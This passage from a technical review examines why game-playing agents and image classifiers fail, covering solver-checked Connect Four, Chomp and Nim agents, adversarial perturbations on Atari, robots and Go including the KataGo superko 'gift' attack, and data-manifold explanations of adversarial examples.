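PPO agents got better at the icy maze early in training, then worse as they settled on their two paths. Agents trained with another method, which reuses stored experience, kept the skill when the store held 100,000 past steps but lost it when the store held only 10,000. A state can therefore appear many times during training and still be missing from the part that shaped the final agent. The resulting fault is excessive invariance. On the upper path, the agent heads for the green goal whatever the signal was. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with evidence of the same effect, including the relay experiments.

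### Checking moves against a perfect player

Researchers can usually judge an agent in robotics or video games only by its score, but some board games are small enough for a computer to work out the right move in every position. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. The game has about $10^{12}$ positions, and the solver in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) evaluates any of them in under a second. Go has no practical solver of this kind, even on a 9×9 board.

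Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, used a solver to ask whether AlphaZero-style agents judge rare positions less accurately than common ones. They ranked Connect Four positions by how often they came up in self-play. The position of rank $n$ appeared with frequency

$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ was between about 0.8 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, the thousandth most common position comes up a thousandth as often as the most common one. The network's error in forecasting the result tended to rise as positions became rarer. The rare positions were mostly late ones, which are easier to solve, so difficulty can't explain the trend. This is good evidence that the training state distribution affects accuracy in ordinary play.

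The results were different in Oware, a game in which players gradually clear the board. Larger networks evaluated endings more accurately than smaller ones, but openings less accurately. In the largest network, the error on openings fell early in training and later rose. Those openings were among the most common positions in the training games, so frequent training on a position did not guarantee that the network would remain accurate on it.

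In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) checked every move of whole games against a solver. They tested ordinary AlphaZero-style agents and a variant that received the solver's help during training. For each game and board size, they trained three agents of each kind and recorded 60 games in which the agents played themselves. They also tested the agents on positions reached by random legal moves.

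| Game | Agent | Games without a mistake | Moves that match the solver | Matches on sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 (58.9%) |
| Connect Four | Solver-supervised | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Solver-supervised | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 (100%) |
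| Chomp, 10×11 | Ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 (40.0%) |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Solver-supervised | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 (82.9%) |

In Connect Four, the ordinary agents did about 20 percentage points worse on sampled positions than in their own games, as the coverage explanation predicts. The comparison is rough, because with 56 positions the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Full games also end with many easy moves. In the sample game that Kong and colleagues print, the last 17 moves all match the solver. The solver also picks the quickest win, so a slower winning move counts as a mismatch.

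Some mismatches were more harmful. In the ordinary agents' games, the first mismatch came around the second move on average. In the sample game, the agent's first move turned a winning position into a losing one.

### Mistakes on the opening move

Chomp starts with a full rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The first player can always win with perfect play, but only two of the 90 possible first moves on a 9×10 board preserve that win, and only one of the 110 on a 10×11 board does.

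The ordinary agents got the first move wrong in all 60 games on each board. Only three agents played on each board, and each probably repeated its own mistake, so these 120 failures are not independent. But all six agents failed in the position they had seen most often. Kong and colleagues trained them by standard self-play, in which every game begins from the full board, and used random starting positions only for testing. Each agent trained for 10 rounds of 700 games, so it started from the full board about 7,000 times. Its failure there is therefore not a coverage gap, and it doesn't involve a small change to a familiar input, because the position was unaltered.

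In sample games on square boards (9×9 and 10×10), the same program found the right move in every winning position. Square boards have a simple strategy. The player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, then copies on one whatever the opponent does on the other. The 9×9 opening has only one winning move, so the rarity of winning moves can't fully explain the program's results on the rectangular boards.

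Kong and colleagues suspect the cause is a weak learning signal, which would be a third kind of cause alongside coverage gaps and local sensitivity. In self-play, the network isn't trained on known correct moves. Its targets come from its own search and from games between two fallible players. A winning first move earns no reward if the player can't follow it up correctly. In the sample game on the 9×10 board, the first player started from a winning position, made a mistake and lost, so as training data the game would label that starting position as a loss.

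They also counted how often the player to move won from a position that was lost according to the solver. This happened in 117 of 814 such positions in the ordinary agents' Connect Four games. The rate was higher for the solver-supervised agents (150 of 863), but they still chose better moves, so these wrong results can't be the only problem.

### What the solver's help changed

The solver-supervised variant adds one term to the ordinary agents' loss $l$:

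$$l_{\text{new}} = l + \lambda\, l_{\text{solver}}.$$

The extra term penalises the network for giving low probability to the solver's best moves, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The solver labels only positions that came up in self-play and takes no part in the search. The network's design is unchanged.

On the 10×11 Chomp board, this was enough for 60 perfect games. A network of this design can therefore represent the right opening move, and the ordinary agents failed to learn it for some other reason. Kong and colleagues also tried giving the ordinary network the last three board positions as input instead of one, in case it lacked information, but this didn't help on either rectangular board.

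The agents that played perfectly on the 10×11 board still got six of the 35 sampled positions wrong. Kong and colleagues suggest that the agents may be brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. If so, better supervision corrected their opening play but left a gap in training coverage elsewhere.

A gap in training coverage might also have contributed to the original mistake. The concentrability coefficient is defined over pairs of states and actions. Every training game contained the opening, but few may have contained the winning first move or the positions that follow it. If the network misjudged those positions, the search would have rejected the winning move. The solver's labels would fix this problem too, because an agent that learns the winning move starts to play it and gains experience of the positions that follow.

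Kong and colleagues list other limits. They tested two small games, used three training runs per setting and examined only each agent's final version. They did not vary the amount of search or the network design, or compare their method with starting self-play from chosen states. They conclude that the results support the weak-signal explanation without fully isolating it. A training run of 7,000 games is also short, and longer training might have corrected the opening.

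Much stronger programs also make mistakes on positions that nobody chose to trick them. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a chess game between Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, and the rival program Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela examined more than a million positions without finding it.

### When the network is a poor fit for the rule

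Zhou and Riis attribute more of the failure to the network. They studied Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can identify winning positions with a short rule, by writing the heap sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the 1s in each column. The player to move is losing if every count is even, and otherwise wins by making every count even. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the counts for the units and the eights are odd, and removing the whole heap of 9 makes both even.

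Neural networks have great difficulty learning whether a count is odd or even. Half a Go board usually gives some clue about who is ahead, but hiding a single heap in Nim can remove every clue, so learning part of the rule doesn't improve the network's predictions. Wrong labels make learning even harder. Zhou and Riis cite their earlier work, in which a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network to guessing.

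They trained AlphaZero-style agents on three sizes of board. The value network learned to pick the winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, a little over 60% with six, and about 50% with seven, which is no better than chance. The seven-heap agent failed even on the opening position, where every training game began. One of the three winning moves there reduces the heap of 11 to 4. After more than 4 million visits, the search had given this move 1.15% of them, less than the 2% it would have received from an equal split among the 49 legal moves.

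The five-heap agent played the opening correctly but failed in a position one move away. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven counters from the last heap. The network gave 97.4% probability to taking eight, which loses. Based on the percentages Zhou and Riis report, the search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 visits and about nine times in more than 4 million. A gap in training coverage could well explain this failure. At the opening the agent almost always removes the whole heap of 9, so its later training games would seldom have included positions with that heap intact.

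Zhou and Riis use "champion" for an agent that wins from the normal starting position and "expert" for one that finds the best move in every legal position. The five-heap agent was nearly a champion but not an expert, and the seven-heap agent was neither.

Two control experiments support their diagnosis. In the first, they replaced the five-heap network with a table that stores a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The table chose the right move about twice as often as the network, which suggests that self-play had supplied enough experience to learn from, but the two predicted the winner about equally well. In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

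Zhou and Riis do not claim to prove that AlphaZero can't learn Nim. They used one main network design, which reads the heaps in order even though the order is irrelevant, and they suggest that a design without this flaw might learn faster. Their explanation also doesn't easily apply to Chomp, where a standard network learned the right opening once it had the solver's labels. Neither team ran the experiment that would separate the two explanations in its own game. Zhou and Riis did not train their Nim network on correct moves from the binary rule, and Kong and colleagues did not replace their Chomp network with a table.

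## What do small changes to familiar positions reveal?

Researchers can also look for the cause of a failure by slightly changing a state that the agent handles correctly and seeing whether its decision goes wrong. An error would suggest local sensitivity, since the original state is familiar and the change is small. But limited training coverage could also explain the error, because a change that looks small on a screen or a board can still produce an input that never came up in training.

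Huang and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2017 on agents that played four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used three training methods and attacked up to three of the best agents for each combination of game and method. Agents from every combination were vulnerable, but those trained with DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the best one, were more vulnerable than those trained with the other two methods, which adjust action probabilities directly.

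Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the change on a few pixels instead of spreading it over the whole screen. For the same total amount of change, this did the most damage. In one Pong image, the most harmful change was a fake ball below the real one. The fake ball covers very few pixels, but Pong never shows two balls, so the agent had never seen such a screen. A person might also hesitate over which ball to follow.

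In other tests, the attacker couldn't see the target's weights, so it calculated the changes on a separately trained agent. These attacks were weaker, and weaker still when the two agents had learned by different methods, but they still lowered the target's score significantly in most games.

### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Agents that act on sensor readings or images are still easy to attack. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control four simulated robots, then altered the readings the agents received. Random changes and targeted attacks had the same size limit. The table gives average scores.

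| Robot | Ordinary agent, no changes | Ordinary agent, random changes | Ordinary agent, worst attack | Robust agent, no changes | Robust agent, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 4,628 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 4,463 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 5,329 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Random changes lowered the ordinary agents' scores by between 1% and 12%, whereas the worst targeted attack reduced each agent's score by more than 90%. Local sensitivity predicts this pattern. Gaps in training coverage may still add to the damage once an attack begins. A few wrong actions can tip a robot into a posture that its agent rarely encountered in training, and the relay experiments showed how often agents fall from such postures without further interference.

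The robust agents, which trained against the strongest attacker available, held up much better under attack, but their scores without an attack were 32% to 72% lower. Li and colleagues argue that this loss is avoidable in principle. If the attacker can only make changes that don't alter the best action, the same policy can be best with or without an attack. In practice, training against the strongest attacker tends to get stuck on cautious, mediocre policies. A variant that adjusts the attacker's strength during training did better than the usual method.

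Other defences clean up the observation before it reaches the agent. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on a lunar landing game and a highway driving simulator. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. Averaging the last few observations worked consistently well, but Mohan and colleagues conclude that no defence yet works everywhere.

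Some researchers try to prove a limit on the damage instead. In the approach that Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, build on, the agent adds random noise to every observation before it acts:

$$\tilde\pi(s_t) = \pi(s_t + \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

An attacker can then only shift the centre of a cloud of noisy inputs. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the agent's behaviour can't change much. For example, if the changes over an episode have a combined length of $\sigma/10$, they can alter the probability of any outcome by at most about 4 percentage points. Li, Panda and Xiang found that training agents to avoid risk generally raised their guaranteed scores, although agents that were too cautious had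 lower guarantees.

These defences all assume that the attacker's changes are small. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*. They used an image generator to replace what the agent sees with a realistic but false picture. In one example, a car approaches a crossing and the attack removes the pedestrians from the camera image. Another version of the attack generates a consistent series of images in which the car has already crossed. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, an undefended agent scored 34.1 without any attack. An agent with one of the strongest defences scored between 28.5 and 30.8 against attacks that add noise, but only 10.6 against a false series of images.

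An agent that drives on when a false camera image shows an empty crossing has made the right decision for the image it received. The false information is enough to cause this failure, without a coverage gap or local sensitivity. But the attack uses the victim's estimates of action values to guide its images, so quirks of the network may account for some of the damage.

### Adding pointless stones to a Go board

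An attacker can't add faint noise to a Go board, because every point is black, white or empty. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for an equivalent by taking positions from real games and adding one or two stones that make no difference to the game. They then checked whether a strong program made a mistake.

In the one-stone version, one player adds a stone and the other passes, so the same player is still to move. In the two-stone version, each player adds a stone. Lan and colleagues used a second program, the examiner, to check that the stones were pointless. The examiner was KataGo's strongest network at the time, searching 800 positions per move. If $V$ is its estimate of the chance of winning, the original position $s$ and the altered position $s'$ must satisfy

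$$|V(s) - V(s')| \le 0.1.$$

Each added move must also be worth about as much as a pass, again to within 0.1. Otherwise, two moves that both mattered could cancel out, and people would struggle to see that nothing had changed. In Go, Lan and colleagues allowed extra moves only inside territory one player already controlled, where people can quickly see that a move is useless.

The examiner uses the same kind of network as the programs under attack, so the added stones might fool it too. To guard against this, Lan and colleagues made it evaluate the best move from the original position as well, and kept the better of the two results.

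They then looked for two kinds of mistake. In a value attack, the target estimates the chance of winning to within 0.15 in the original position but is wrong by at least 0.5 in the altered one. In a policy attack, the target switches from a good move to one that lowers the chance of winning by at least 0.5. The examiner must rate the first move as good in both positions and the second as bad in both. This rules out cases where the added stones made a different move better.

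A typical game offered about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to check. Lan and colleagues first reduced the number of candidates by working backwards from the end of each game. If a move still gains something late in the game, it would probably have gained something earlier as well, so they didn't test it again. They then used a simple inequality. If the target's estimate $v(s')$ is wrong by at least 0.5, and the examiner's values for the two positions differ by at most 0.1, then

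$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge 0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4.$$

Testing this condition takes only one quick evaluation by the target, because the examiner has already calculated $V(s)$. The test eliminated more than 99% of the candidates, and in most cases the whole procedure was over 100 times faster than checking everything.

### How often the programs failed

Lan and colleagues attacked four programs on 99 games, some played by professionals and some by AlphaGo programs. The table shows results for the networks without search. An attack on a game counts as a success if at least one altered position from that game causes the mistake.

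| Program | Mistake | Games, one stone | Games, up to two stones | Average number of positions the target evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Wrong evaluation | 99% | 100% | 6,152 |
| Leela Zero | Wrong evaluation | 90% | 98% | 37,533 |
| ELF OpenGo | Wrong evaluation | 92% | 100% | 11,108 |
| CGI | Wrong evaluation | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| KataGo | Losing move | 70% | 92% | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | Losing move | 92% | 97% | 17,218 |
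| ELF OpenGo | Losing move | 93% | 97% | 16,387 |
| CGI | Losing move | 87% | 96% | 16,495 |

With up to two added stones, the success rate was above 90% for every program and both kinds of mistake. The last column roughly indicates how rare the failures are, because the search tries candidates in a fixed order rather than targeting the program's mistakes. KataGo's network, however, chose a losing move in only about one in 140,000 of the positions tried. Ordinary play would seldom reveal a fault that rare, which again fits local sensitivity. CGI's evaluations went wrong after about 40 attempts, which suggests a much broader fault.

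Games between unequal players were harder to attack. Lan and colleagues had a strong version of KataGo play a weaker version that searched only five positions per move, and the one-stone policy attack failed on all 20 games. This was probably because one side was so far ahead that hardly any single move could lose the game. The evaluation of such a position also strongly favors one side, so reversing it takes a bigger change.

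Search reduced these errors only when there was enough of it. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games. With 25 simulations (their term for visits) per move, adding up to two stones still led KataGo to choose a losing move in every game. With 50, it led to a wrong evaluation in 11 games (58%) and a losing move in 13 (68%). The paper's summary gives 58% as the figure for losing moves, but the detailed results give it for wrong evaluations.

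Very small amounts of search made KataGo easier to attack. One added stone was enough to produce a losing move in 84% of games without search and in 100% with five simulations. If the network gives the right move almost no probability, a short search may never try it. These searches are all far shorter than the 4,096 visits at which the cyclic attack beat KataGo.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them, and agreed about the rest after more thought and discussion. They recognised as mistakes all of the wrong moves made by networks without search and 70% of those made by programs with search, because search tends to remove obvious blunders and leave subtle ones.

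The method also worked in NoGo, a relative of Go in which capturing is illegal. The target had won all 1,000 of its games against an older kind of program. In 10 of 20 test games, Lan and colleagues found a losing move by the target that this much weaker program could identify as a mistake.

### The moves behind the board

Wang and colleagues object that these altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes in recent moves as well as the stones on the board, so the altered history implies that KataGo itself has just chosen a poor move. They also point out that an attacker who could force a move on KataGo would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

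The first objection matters for the cause of the failures because KataGo would hardly ever waste a turn while a large group was at stake, so histories like this were probably very rare in its training. The one-stone version has a similar problem, since its history contains a mid-game pass. The altered position differs from a familiar one by very few stones, but such states may have come up so rarely in training that it falls in a coverage gap.

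Lan and colleagues argue that because a human can take over a game of Go from any legal state, a program that has learned the game well should also find a decent move in any legal state. This is a good reason to call the failures real faults, but it does not show that local sensitivity causes them, because the coverage explanation predicts failures in rare legal states.

One of Lan and colleagues' examples suggests that the move history matters a great deal. Black can win by playing at E1, which kills a large white group. After the researchers added two useless stones in distant parts of the board, KataGo with 50 simulations played elsewhere to save four of its own stones. But when the network received the same board with White's real last move, at E3, listed last, it chose E1 without any search. The stones were the same in both cases, so the order of the moves must have caused the mistake.

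Lan and colleagues conclude that many of the policy attacks succeed because the networks rely too heavily on the last move. Training could produce this reliance because, in ordinary games, the opponent's last move is often a good guide to where to play next, so a network that follows it will usually do well. If strong players seldom make a pointless move during an urgent fight, training will do little to correct this reliance.

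Both explanations may apply, as with the toy agent whose input $z$ was always 0 in training. The network is locally sensitive to the move history, possibly because the last move was rarely far from the most urgent part of the board in training.

Lan and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by averaging the network's move probabilities over two orders of the recent moves. On the AlphaGo Zero games, the success rate of the policy attack fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The attack still succeeded on most games, so the last move may not be the only problem. But the misleading order still made up half of the average, so a confident mistake could survive the averaging.

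A cleaner experiment would keep each altered board but replace its history with a plausible one, in which the useless stones were played early and the last moves were natural. Any failures that disappeared would be due to the unusual history, while those that remained would show that the network reacts wrongly to the stones themselves. Lan and colleagues' example is a single case of this comparison. Repeating it across all their failures would show how much of the 92% depends on history.

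Lan and colleagues placed stones of both colours, but an opponent controls only one. They had no systematic way of leading a program into the positions they found.

### When the decision should change and doesn't

So far, the changes to the input were meant to leave the right answer alone. The opposite fault, excessive invariance, appears only when a small change alters the right answer. A measure of it can follow the same pattern as the measure of sensitivity. For an agent that decides correctly in state $s$, let

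$$q(s) = \min\{\|\delta\| : y(s+\delta) \neq y(s) \ \text{and}\ \pi(s+\delta) = \pi(s)\}.$$

The quantity $q(s)$ is the size of the smallest change to state $s$ that alters the right decision $y$ without altering the agent's decision $\pi$. A small $q(s)$ means that the agent misses a distinction close to a state it handles well.

Tseng and colleagues found a likely case in KataGo that depends on an obscure rule. Two players could otherwise capture and recapture forever, so most rule sets include a superko rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier state of the game. Positional superko forbids repeating any earlier arrangement of stones, while situational superko forbids it only if the same player would also be next to move.

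Three points lie in a row, with a white stone in the middle and the other two points empty. White adds a stone on the left, which leaves the pair with a single liberty on the right. Black plays there and captures both. White now wants to capture Black's new stone by playing in the middle again, but this would restore the position from before White's first move.

Under positional superko, White can't recapture immediately, but can after making a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, because the board is then different. Under situational superko, White can recapture immediately, because the arrangement first occurred with White to move and would now occur with Black to move. Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one".

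Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that beats KataGo with this pattern. In what they called the gift attack, the adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones where the ban on recapturing lets a dead group make a second eye and come back to life. The adversary won 91% of games against a KataGo network from December 2023 that used 512 visits, well above the 64 visits they estimate it needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training that network.

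The move seems pointless. It would gain KataGo nothing even without a superko rule, and a human could avoid the trap by not offering the stones. *Positional adversarial training* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a web page that accompanies the study, describes one game move by move. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm, and it kept doing this in two places. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board. After that, offering stones there would let the adversary save its whole group. KataGo did so at move 344. At move 366, it made the same mistake on the left and lost its lead.

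Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who had beaten a top program with the cyclic attack, also made the gift attack work by hand, but only against KataGo at one visit. At 256 and 512 visits, he could build the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the gift. The web page suggests that the timing of the gift depends on how highly KataGo rates moves elsewhere, which would mean the gift isn't an automatic response to the shape.

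### A common shape with a rare exception

David Wu, KataGo's creator, looked at the network's raw outputs in these positions. When he changed the superko rule, which is one of the network's inputs, the predictions stayed the same. He says the choice between versions of superko makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, so the ban on repetition doesn't apply and the shape is harmless. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from these harmless cases and fails to distinguish the exception.

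If Wu is right, the failure involves both excessive invariance and limited coverage. The network's evaluation stays the same even when a change in the rules or in the order of earlier moves makes a harmless gift disastrous. The shape was common in training, but it probably appeared very rarely with a superko ban that mattered. Whether this counts as a coverage gap depends on how finely positions are grouped.

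Like the maze agent that stopped using the coloured signal, KataGo's network had little to gain from using the superko rule, because the rule almost never affected the result.

KataGo's network also has an input that marks moves superko forbids, but it covers only the current move, so it doesn't rule out the mistake. When KataGo is deciding whether to give away the stones, the recapture is still two moves away and isn't marked yet, so the network or the search has to predict the ban.

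Wu describes the fault as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which explains why extra search corrects it more easily than the weakness behind the cyclic attack. After the attack became known, Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the adversary's positions, so the fault wasn't limited to one version. Adding such positions to KataGo's training stopped this particular adversary.

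The gift attack fits the formula for $q(s)$ less neatly than it fits Wu's description. In the harmless version, KataGo loses nothing whether it offers the stones or makes another move. In the dangerous version, it must avoid the offer, so fewer moves are acceptable. The fault is easier to see in the network's evaluation, which should fall sharply after the gift when the ban applies and hardly change when it doesn't.

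### The same fault in image classifiers

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had described excessive invariance in image classifiers several years earlier, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built classifiers that can run backwards, from output to image. The output contains the scores for each class and, separately, all the other information about the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the other information from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the class scores of the first. The scores therefore depended on almost nothing that a person would use to recognise the picture.

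In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that small changes to an image, as well as large ones, can expose a classifier's failure to change its label when the correct answer changes. They also showed that defences against local sensitivity can make this failure worse. They altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits, while keeping the changes within the limit that robust classifiers could withstand. The robust classifiers often kept the old label, as their designers had intended for every change of that size.

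Guaranteeing that a classifier keeps its decision for every change up to a set limit can conflict with accuracy if the limit is too large. Suppose the right label changes once an image has moved a distance of 0.3 in some direction, but a classifier provably keeps its decision for every change up to 0.4. If it labels the original image correctly, it must be wrong on every image between 0.3 and 0.4 in that direction. Better training can't remove this error while the guarantee holds. A limit that is safe for one image may be too large for another that is closer to a change of class.

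Later work tried to reduce both faults. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on examples of both and achieved fairly good resistance to each. This worked only if the two kinds of example were mixed during training, rather than presented one after the other. They also found that an earlier automatic method for making invariance examples often mislabelled them, so they used human judgements.

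The fault appears in classifiers of photographs as well as handwritten digits. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, altered a photograph step by step towards a picture of something else, choosing directions in which the classifier's confidence barely changed. The resulting images looked like other classes, but the classifier still gave them the original label with high confidence. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the first image to the last, so these blind spots were connected to ordinary photographs.

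### What failures near familiar inputs can show

A mistake on an input very similar to a familiar one is evidence of local sensitivity only if both inputs have the same right answer. Lan and colleagues checked this carefully in Go, but their examiner shared its design with the target programs.

Such a mistake also doesn't rule out a coverage gap, so it helps to look at what changed. Lan and colleagues' attack changed the stones and the move history together, and only the history clearly looks unlike anything in KataGo's training. Reports of such attacks would be more informative if they gave the failure rate for random changes of the same size, as Li, Lv and colleagues did for their robots, and an estimate of how often similar inputs occurred in training.

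Tests that only change inputs in ways that preserve the right answer can't detect excessive invariance. Such tests would count KataGo's insensitivity to the superko rule as stability. Finding this fault also requires pairs of similar inputs with different right answers, such as the same Go position under positional and situational superko.

The problem with the move history could also apply to images. A slightly noisy photograph looks familiar to a person, but some researchers argue that the noise moves it off the data manifold, the thin region of input space that contains natural images, and so makes it unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

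## Are failures under tiny perturbations really gaps in the training data?

If faint noise moves a photograph off the data manifold, the region where natural images lie, then a failure that looks like local sensitivity is also a failure of training coverage. This argument requires that an image can be almost identical to a training image and still lie outside that region.

### The data manifold

A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers, or one point in 784-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like television static. Digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of the loops. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) used a network that compresses each digit into 16 numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If 16 numbers are roughly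 enough, the digits lie on or near a 16-dimensional surface, and the other 768 directions lead away from it.

The corner pixels of these pictures are always black. Turning one of them very slightly grey makes no visible difference, but the collection contains no picture with a grey corner. Stutz and colleagues point out that such a picture has zero probability under the data distribution, however small the change.

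The edge of the manifold is much harder to find for photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022) note in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that different lenses and file compression leave their own faint marks on real pictures, so it is often unclear whether a given pattern of noise could have come from a camera.

### What training leaves open

A classifier that resists every change up to size $\varepsilon$ has to be right on the manifold and also everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of it. This surrounding region, the tube, extends in every direction of the image space, even though the manifold itself is thin. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how little of the tube a training set can reach. Suppose a network learns the right label for every possible change up to size $\varepsilon$ around each of $n$ training images. If the image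 space has $d$ dimensions and the manifold $M$ has $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the share of the tube that this covers is at most

$$\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}(M)},$$

where $V_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions.

For example, let the manifold be a flat sheet, so that the tube is the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of the sheet. Put a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training point. Each ball meets the sheet in a disc. If the areas of the discs add up to the area of the sheet, the balls fill at most two thirds of the tube in three dimensions, and at most about a quarter of 1% in 784 dimensions. For a 16-dimensional manifold in 784 dimensions, the share is less than one part in $10^{16}$. In high dimensions most of the tube's volume lies near its outer edge, where balls centred on the manifold have almost no width.

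Missing training data make failure possible but not inevitable, because a classifier can still be right in places the data don't reach. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare a learner that is reliable only inside the balls around its training examples with one that copies the label of the nearest example. When the two classes are parallel flat sheets, the first learner needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as the second, or 256 times as many for $k = 16$. Moving straight off one sheet hardly affects which sheet is closest, so the nearest-example method labels the empty space sensibly.

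Shamir and colleagues argue that neural networks extend their labels badly because doing so makes training easier. They illustrate this with a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of red and blue examples arranged on it like a chessboard. The network they trained separated the colours with a boundary that lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones, rather than with the obvious vertical walls between them. The network labels everything above the boundary red and everything below it blue. Every training example is on the correct side, but a red example only has to move down slightly for the network to label it blue.

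In this dimpled manifold model, training first moves the boundary quickly towards the manifold, where it stays close, and then slowly forms dimples around the examples. Steep slopes at right angles to the manifold let shallow dimples separate neighbouring examples without sharp bends. Training builds these slopes in the model, whereas in the toy case with an unvisited direction the harmful slope was left over from the random starting weights. Shamir and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The average distance from test images to the boundary dropped during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further.

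### Attacks that stay on the manifold

If leaving the manifold causes the failures, attacks that stay on it should behave differently. To test this, Stutz and colleagues needed pictures whose manifold they knew exactly. They wrote a program that draws the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating each letter by random amounts. The program, $\mathrm{dec}$, turns a list of settings $z$ into a picture. An ordinary attack changes the pixels of the finished picture, but an on-manifold attack changes the settings and draws the letter again:

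$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the change to the settings, $\eta$ is its maximum size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ on the correct label $y$. The result is always a picture that the program could have drawn. No such program exists for handwritten characters or pictures of clothing, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each class and changed its settings instead. Some of these attacks removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

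Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures, with five networks at each size. With more training pictures, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, and their success rate closely followed the error rate on ordinary test pictures. This link was weaker for clothing, where the generators were less faithful. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often whether the test error was high or low. When the researchers looked for the point on the letter manifold closest to an ordinary adversarial example, they almost always got the original picture back, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold.

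They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, which more training examples reduce. The coverage explanation fits this well. It also fits the result for ordinary attacks, because extra pictures from the same program never include the off-manifold changes that these attacks use. But local sensitivity would also remain after training on more of these pictures, so the result for ordinary attacks doesn't favour either explanation.

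A mistake can also be on the manifold and very close to a typical input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes that form concentric spheres. They proved an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake, which holds for any model with a given error rate. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 apart. If a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the surface, the average distance from a point to the nearest mistake is at most about 0.14.

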